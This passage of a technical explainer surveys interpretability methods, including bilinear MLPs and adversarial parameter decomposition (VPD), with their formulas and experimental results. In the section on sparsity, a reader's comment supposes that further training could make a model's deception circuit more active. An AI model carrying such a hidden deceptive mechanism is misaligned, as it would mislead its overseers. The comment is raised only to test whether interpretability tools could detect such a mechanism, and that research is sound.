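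On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the groups steered the models better than public SAEs in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. They detected concepts about as well as SAEs did. But the tests used at most 400 groups, and the steering comparison used only 100. Nobody has shown that the method can find the many thousands of specific features that large SAEs do.

### Bilinear MLPs

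The remaining approach is to train networks whose MLPs have no thresholds. Sharkey proposed it in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023). A bilinear MLP computes

g = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), y = Pg,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This is the gated MLP of a Llama model without the SiLU function. No neuron switches on or off, so there are no polytopes, and the same quadratic formula holds everywhere.

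Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed how to read that formula from the weights. The output along any chosen direction has the form xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights and the direction. Such a matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors q_i with eigenvalues λ_i, and the output equals

λ_1 (q_1 · x)² + λ_2 (q_2 · x)² + …

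A neuron that multiplies x1 by x2 is a simple example. Its output can be written as

x1x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)².

At (2, 1), this is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. If either input is zero, the two terms cancel, so the output is nonzero only when both inputs are nonzero. With cos a and cos b as inputs, the neuron computes cos a cos b, a product used in modular addition.

This makes interactions between features much simpler. If two features have directions d_a and d_b and strengths z_a and z_b, their interaction adds 2 z_a z_b (d_aᵀQd_b) to the output, whatever other features are present. In a ReLU layer, by contrast, a third feature can switch off the neuron through which the first two interact.

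Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a small language model trained on simple stories. One SAE latent on the MLP's output promotes words like "good" after "not" or "never". It becomes active when a negation latent and a latent that promotes negative words are active together. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's activation. They chose this circuit by hand, but results were similar across three bilinear language models, where a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 and two gave more than 0.75 for most latents. These figures cover only inputs on which the latent was active.

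The eigenvectors were also fairly stable across training runs in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The top eigenvector for each digit had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs. That is encouraging compared with SAEs, although these networks were far smaller than a language model.

The method can't explain an existing model with ordinary MLPs because it requires training a bilinear model, and the evidence on whether bilinear models perform as well is mixed. Pearce and colleagues got the same loss as with standard gated MLPs for equal training time, and a slightly worse loss for equal data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear MLPs sometimes perform worse, and proposes an activation function that closes the gap while keeping the useful structure in the weights.

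Researchers using a bilinear model still need meaningful output directions, which usually come from an SAE. The eigenvectors may not each have a single meaning, because they are always perpendicular and features in superposition are not.

Depth is another difficulty, because the degree of the polynomial doubles with each bilinear layer and reaches 1,024 after ten. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the approach to whole transformers by also using a bilinear form of attention. It represents the network as a tree of small weight tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), because the single tensor for a deep network can be too large to write out. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) gives a different reason to avoid polytopes. It argues that piecewise-linear networks entangle their representations, so suppressing one behavior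 risks damaging others. The field is still small, and the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works that use tensors for interpretability.

### What happens to the original nonlinearity?

Transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms replace an MLP's nonlinearity with a simpler one. They explain the original MLP only to the extent that they respond to input changes as it does, and the Jacobians suggest that transcoders match it poorly. Bilinear MLPs avoid thresholds by changing the architecture, so the explanation is exact but applies to a different kind of network.

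Jacobian SAEs and neuron groups keep the network's own neurons and come closest to explaining its nonlinearity. A Jacobian SAE measures the nonlinearity's local effect between two sets of directions, while neuron groups sort the nonlinearity's results into reusable parts. Neither method briefly describes which combinations of features push a neuron across its threshold.

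## Does decomposing parameters give a better unit than either?

Parameter decomposition leaves a network's nonlinearities in place and splits up the weights between them. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, who co-wrote both the polytope paper and Conjecture's first report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), had moved to this approach by early 2025 because they saw activations as what a network's mechanisms act on rather than the mechanisms themselves. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of their latest method describes activations as the inputs and outputs of a model's computations.

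Transcoders describe how a layer turns its input into its output, but they use different functions from the network's own. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that this mismatch makes it hard to edit a network's weights predictably, or to tell whether an explanation will hold for a different kind of text. Pieces of the weights don't have this problem, because any combination of them is a set of weights for the same network.

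A network's weights together form one long vector, and a parameter component is a vector of the same length. The components should add up to the network's weights. On any one input, a few of them should be enough to reproduce the output. Each should also be as simple as possible, since otherwise the whole network could count as a single component. In Goodfire's example, a model's weights might encode both that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. The model doesn't need the fact about Paris to answer a prompt about the sky, so removing that fact's component from the weights shouldn't change the answer.

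### From attributions to adversaries

Braun, Bushnaq, Sharkey and two colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Sharkey described it as a sort of "model unmerging", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. APD used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed on a given input, then trained the few largest contributors to reproduce the network's output. Each component was as large as the whole network, so 100 components needed 100 times the memory. Gradients are also unreliable for predicting the effect of removing a component, because they measure the effect of a tiny change. For example, if an attention head already gives one token nearly all its attention, the gradient is close to zero, even though removing a component might redirect the attention completely.

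*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (June 2025), replaced the full-size components with subcomponents, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. Researchers can group these into larger components afterwards. SPD also replaced the gradients with a separate network trained to predict how far each subcomponent can be removed on each input, and it tests the predictions by removing random amounts. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, in which players pull out blocks while keeping the tower standing. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) credits SPD with reducing the computation needed and making the results less sensitive to settings. But researchers had tested it mainly on toy models.

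Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in May 2026, was the first version to decompose a whole language model. It mainly adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals and a penalty on subcomponents that are needed too often.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ.

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the input with V_c and outputs U_c scaled by the result. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so together they always add up to exactly the original matrix. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so VPD can separate mechanisms that act on features in superposition.

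Every subcomponent has a causal importance g_c, between 0 and 1, for each token. If g_c is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should leave the model's output unchanged, whereas a subcomponent with a g_c of 1 has to stay. A separate transformer predicts these values from the model's activations, except for the remainder, whose importance is always 0.

To test the predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask between g_c and 1:

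m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, with r_c between 0 and 1.

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1. If the importance is 0.3 and r_c is 0.5, the mask is 0.65. The model runs with the masked weights, and training penalizes any change in its predictions. The KL divergence measures this change. It is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

Stochastic masks use random values of r_c, while adversarial masks use values that an optimizer chooses to change the output as much as possible. To see why random values aren't enough, suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0, but 50 of them each add 0.1 to some output and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the output unchanged, and random masks typically shift it by only about 0.3. An adversarial mask can keep the positive ones and remove the negative ones, which shifts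 the output by 5.

An adversary can also be too strong. In theories of superposition, the mechanisms a network isn't using still add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. An adversary with complete freedom could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction, making harmless mechanisms look important. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same values of r_c for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find faults that recur.

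The full training loss has five terms:

L = β_1 (adversarial error) + β_2 (stochastic error) + β_3 (importance) + β_4 (frequency) + β_5 (size of Δ).

The importance term sums g_c^p over all subcomponents and tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.25 adds 0.06 to the term at the start and 0.57 at the end, so the term gradually comes to resemble a count of the subcomponents in use.

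The frequency term is there because a rank-one matrix can still contain two unrelated mechanisms. If both write along the same direction U, then

U V_Aᵀ + U V_Bᵀ = U (V_A + V_B)ᵀ,

which is also rank-one. The importance term doesn't favor separating them if they are never needed at the same time. The frequency term charges s log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent whose importances add up to s over a batch. A merged subcomponent needed on eight tokens costs 25.4, while two separate ones needed on four tokens each cost 18.6 together. Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the logarithm, but they settled on it largely by trial and error.

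### Why removal in any combination should prevent splitting

The frequency term rewards narrow subcomponents, which could encourage the feature splitting that affects SAEs, but a requirement that Bushnaq and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness should prevent this. The important subcomponents must be enough to reproduce the output whether the unimportant ones are on, off or partly on, in any combination.

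If a layer passes on two inputs unchanged, its weight matrix W is the identity. The natural subcomponents are one that copies x1 and another that copies x2, and both are important at the input (1, 1). If we add a subcomponent that reads and writes along the direction of (1, 1), it can produce the output (1, 1) by itself, so we could mark it as the only important one and halve the importance penalty. Feature absorption in SAEs is much the same shortcut.

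In VPD, the shortcut fails because the masks can turn the two copying subcomponents back on. If they are on and the remainder is off, the output is (2, 2) instead of (1, 1). If they are off and the remainder is on, the output is (0, 0), because the remainder is equal and opposite to the extra subcomponent and cancels it. Only the original pair gives the right output under every permitted mask.

The same requirement rules out memorization. Someone could invent a component for each training example that gives the right output only for that example, plus a final component to make the sum correct. Running only the important component for each example would reproduce every output perfectly without revealing anything about the network. But turning on the components invented for other examples would make the output wrong.

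It also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should work for both. For each input, the additional subcomponents are unimportant, so leaving them on does no harm.

### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 non-embedding weight matrices, which contain about 28 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average token used 205 of them, or eight to nine per matrix.

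The live subcomponents make up only part of the weights. The ranks of the 24 matrices can total up to 18,432, but the 9,972 live subcomponents are rank-one, so they can account for at most 9,972 of that. The query matrix of the second attention layer has only 15 live subcomponents, although its rank could be 768. The rest of the weights is in the dead subcomponents and the remainder, so the method treats much of the weights as making almost no difference to the output.

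The table shows how well the model predicted text with different masks and without the remainder. Recovered compute is the share of the original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Recovered compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
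| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the unimportant subcomponents raises the model's loss from 2.72 to 2.94 and its perplexity from about 15 to 19, so they do have some effect. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results favorably with the 10% figure for GPT-4, because that experiment replaced the activations of only one layer. But the comparison is rough, since it assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well.

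The adversary did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. A divergence of 0.83 means that the masks typically divide the probability of the tokens the original model would have produced by about 2.3. At 25, the factor is in the tens of billions. These masks change only subcomponents that the method had marked as at least partly removable, so the decomposition falls well short of mechanistic faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness desirable, because of the noise problem. They think much more robustness is achievable, but don't yet know how much is necessary.

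### How does VPD compare with transcoders?

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLP layers at once. VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active units, whether counted per matrix or per MLP, and for the same total number of active parameters.

The comparison favored VPD because its training targets the model's final output, while transcoders usually learn to reproduce each layer's output separately. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's general advantage disappeared. But these transcoders worked well only with the kind of input they had trained on, which was either the original model's activations or activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss for ordinary transcoders and for VPD.

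| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A transcoder that copied its layer faithfully would do about equally well in both columns. These transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD's consistency is good evidence that its subcomponents stay closer to the original computation, though VPD loses some accuracy.

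To compare how coherent the units were, the researchers showed a language model several examples that activated a unit and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. These results exclude importances below 0.1, and discarding those greatly improved VPD's scores.

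VPD also did better than transcoders on feature splitting. As the number of available subcomponents increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different count from the one above), while the number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. In a second test, 57% of the latents in a small ordinary transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents. This is weaker evidence than the steady count, because subcomponents from different VPD runs often don't resemble one another closely, so few could have several matches even if splitting had occurred.

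### Attention across several heads

Black and colleagues had left open how to extend polytopes to attention. VPD needs no special version for it, because an attention layer has weight matrices too. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from an earlier one. If the query and key matrices are both sums of subcomponents, the score that head h gives an earlier token s from the current token t is a sum over pairs:

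score = Σ (V_q · x_t) (U_qʰ · R U_kʰ) (V_k · x_s).

The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the query subcomponent q and the key subcomponent k. The middle factor depends only on the weights and on the distance between the tokens, which determines the rotation R.

One pair accounted for much of the second layer's attention to recent tokens. Both of its subcomponents were important on more than 96% of tokens. They had their largest weights in the head that attends most to the previous token, but also had substantial weights in other heads. Removing the pair's contribution from the scores destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Other pairs were more specialized, and one seemed to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be".

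This is a clear advantage over methods that take a whole head as the unit. However, the decomposition covers only the attention scores. A nonlinear function then turns the scores into weights, so removing one pair can change the influence of all the others.

### Six subcomponents or 150?

The adversary mattered when Bushnaq and colleagues looked for circuits. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. When they simply removed all the others, six subcomponents were enough, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

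The six subcomponents form two pathways. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. The other detects that "lost" is a verb that a pronoun might follow. But when an adversary could turn the other subcomponents partly or fully back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Identifying the six therefore shows how the network can produce "her", but not why the rest of the network doesn't produce a different answer.

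A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents. Adversarial masks still reduced the probability to 0.443, so this set wasn't fully robust. The set for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared in the first set at the same positions. The researchers traced only the main pathways in each set. They suspect that many circuits found by other methods are misleadingly small for the same reason.

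Subcomponents can also be edited directly. One responded to the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". The researchers changed its output direction so that the model completed the eyes with an "o", producing shocked faces. They acknowledge that they picked an easy case and that a standard fine-tuning method still did somewhat better.

### What VPD borrows from polytopes and latents

In a ReLU network, the activation pattern already determines which weights contribute to the output. In the two-neuron example, y = h1 + h2, the second neuron is off at (2, 3) because x1 − x2 is −1. Its output weight multiplies zero, so removing that weight doesn't affect y. Its input weights can also be removed, because scaling them by any m between 0 and 1 gives the neuron an input of −m, which never turns it on. (With a positive bias, removing the input weights could turn it on.) If each neuron's weights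 were a subcomponent, the second neuron's subcomponent would have zero causal importance here because the neuron is off.

VPD has the same general form as the rank-one sum for a polytope's map, with pieces and gates that determine which pieces count, but it learns both instead of taking them from the neurons. Its pieces, called subcomponents, can read and write along any direction. A subcomponent can be unimportant while the neurons it feeds are on, as long as removing it leaves the final output unchanged. Two inputs in different polytopes can therefore have the same important subcomponents, which is close to what Black and colleagues wanted from grouping polytopes with similar maps.

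But VPD's gates are much harder to understand than a neuron's gate, which is a single inequality. VPD's importances come from an eight-layer transformer with roughly 540 million parameters, going by its published dimensions, or about 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain. Its inputs are the activations at all 24 matrices, and it can use information from later tokens. The original model runs without this transformer, but researchers need it to identify which subcomponents matter on a new input.

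Subcomponents also resemble transcoder latents, but a latent has its own threshold and replaces part of the MLP, while a subcomponent is a linear part of one matrix. Decomposing the MLP's two matrices leaves the neurons between them in place.

VPD therefore keeps the network's nonlinearities but doesn't explain them. To trace a circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues estimate the influence of one subcomponent on another by multiplying a gradient by the first subcomponent's activation and causal importance. Suppose two fully important subcomponents each add 0.6 to a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1. The neuron outputs 0.2, and its gradient with respect to each contribution is 1, so each subcomponent's estimated influence is 0.6. Removing either one would turn the neuron off, lowering its output by 0.2. The estimated influences add up to six times the neuron's output, and they don't show that the neuron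 is active only when both subcomponents contribute.

The researchers acknowledge that a graph of such influences can't compute the model's output. They made a preliminary estimate of how often subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons on the same tokens. In the first layer, most pairs hardly interacted. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents, or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. This pattern is encouraging because unrelated mechanisms would interfere if they shared neurons heavily. But the second layer had many more interactions, and the measure ignores whether an interaction affects the output.

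The target model uses GELU, a smooth activation function, so it has no exact polytopes to compare these pieces with. Researchers could decompose a ReLU model and compare causal importances with activation patterns directly, but nobody appears to have done this yet.

### Sparsity, scale and ground truth

A reader commenting on the forum post that announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* questioned the assumption that each mechanism matters on only a small share of tokens. The mechanisms that people most need to understand might be in use much of the time, and further training could make a circuit for deception far more active. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find common mechanisms, such as the pair that attends to recent tokens, but conceded that it would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. Separating circuits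 that are used on many tokens but not all should lower the training loss, but it's unclear whether the current optimization would separate them.

Sources also disagree about whether parameter decomposition is ready for large models. The forum post called it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the models used in demonstrations are still one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models, for which SAEs are publicly available. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing activation-based method, describes VPD's decompositions of larger models as uninterpretable and poor for editing. For now, the claim that VPD is ready for large models is a prediction.

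Work on VPD also hasn't established that there is one correct set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent to its nearest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. Transcoders, which VPD is meant to improve on, were more consistent when trained in the usual way, scoring 0.81, but scored only 0.44 when trained on the final output as VPD is.

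They reply that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than consistency. This is reasonable, but it gives less reason to hope that subcomponents are the network's true mechanisms. It also makes the adversarial tests more important, and their results are mixed.

### Decomposing only what matters for a task

In the main follow-up so far, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) choose some target text and look only for the subcomponents that process it, rather than decomposing the whole model. The remainder Δ is now large and contains everything else. It stays on for ordinary text, but an adversary can remove it on the target text, which forces the subcomponents to process that text without it.

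After testing the method on toy models and two short Python phrases, they applied it to CSS, the code that styles web pages, using the same four-layer model. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these behaved much like the original on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) and much less like it on other languages (2 or more). Removing certain CSS-specific subcomponents damaged the model's predictions for CSS but didn't change its predictions for other languages.

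Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a more demanding test on the Python phrases again, this time in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had memorized the conventional lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and they found 248 subcomponents for the two phrases. They then chose two pairs of subcomponents, each made up of one specific to the numpy phrase and one specific to the pandas phrase, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions for most other text barely changed. Training had never rewarded this kind of rewiring, so its success is some of the best evidence that the subcomponents correspond to real steps in the computation.

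Short memorized phrases are easy to edit, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge, and broader knowledge will probably be harder. The method can also miss a mechanism if the network has a backup for it, because the backup alone may reproduce the output. The target text covers only part of the activation space, so the subcomponents differ from those a full decomposition would find.
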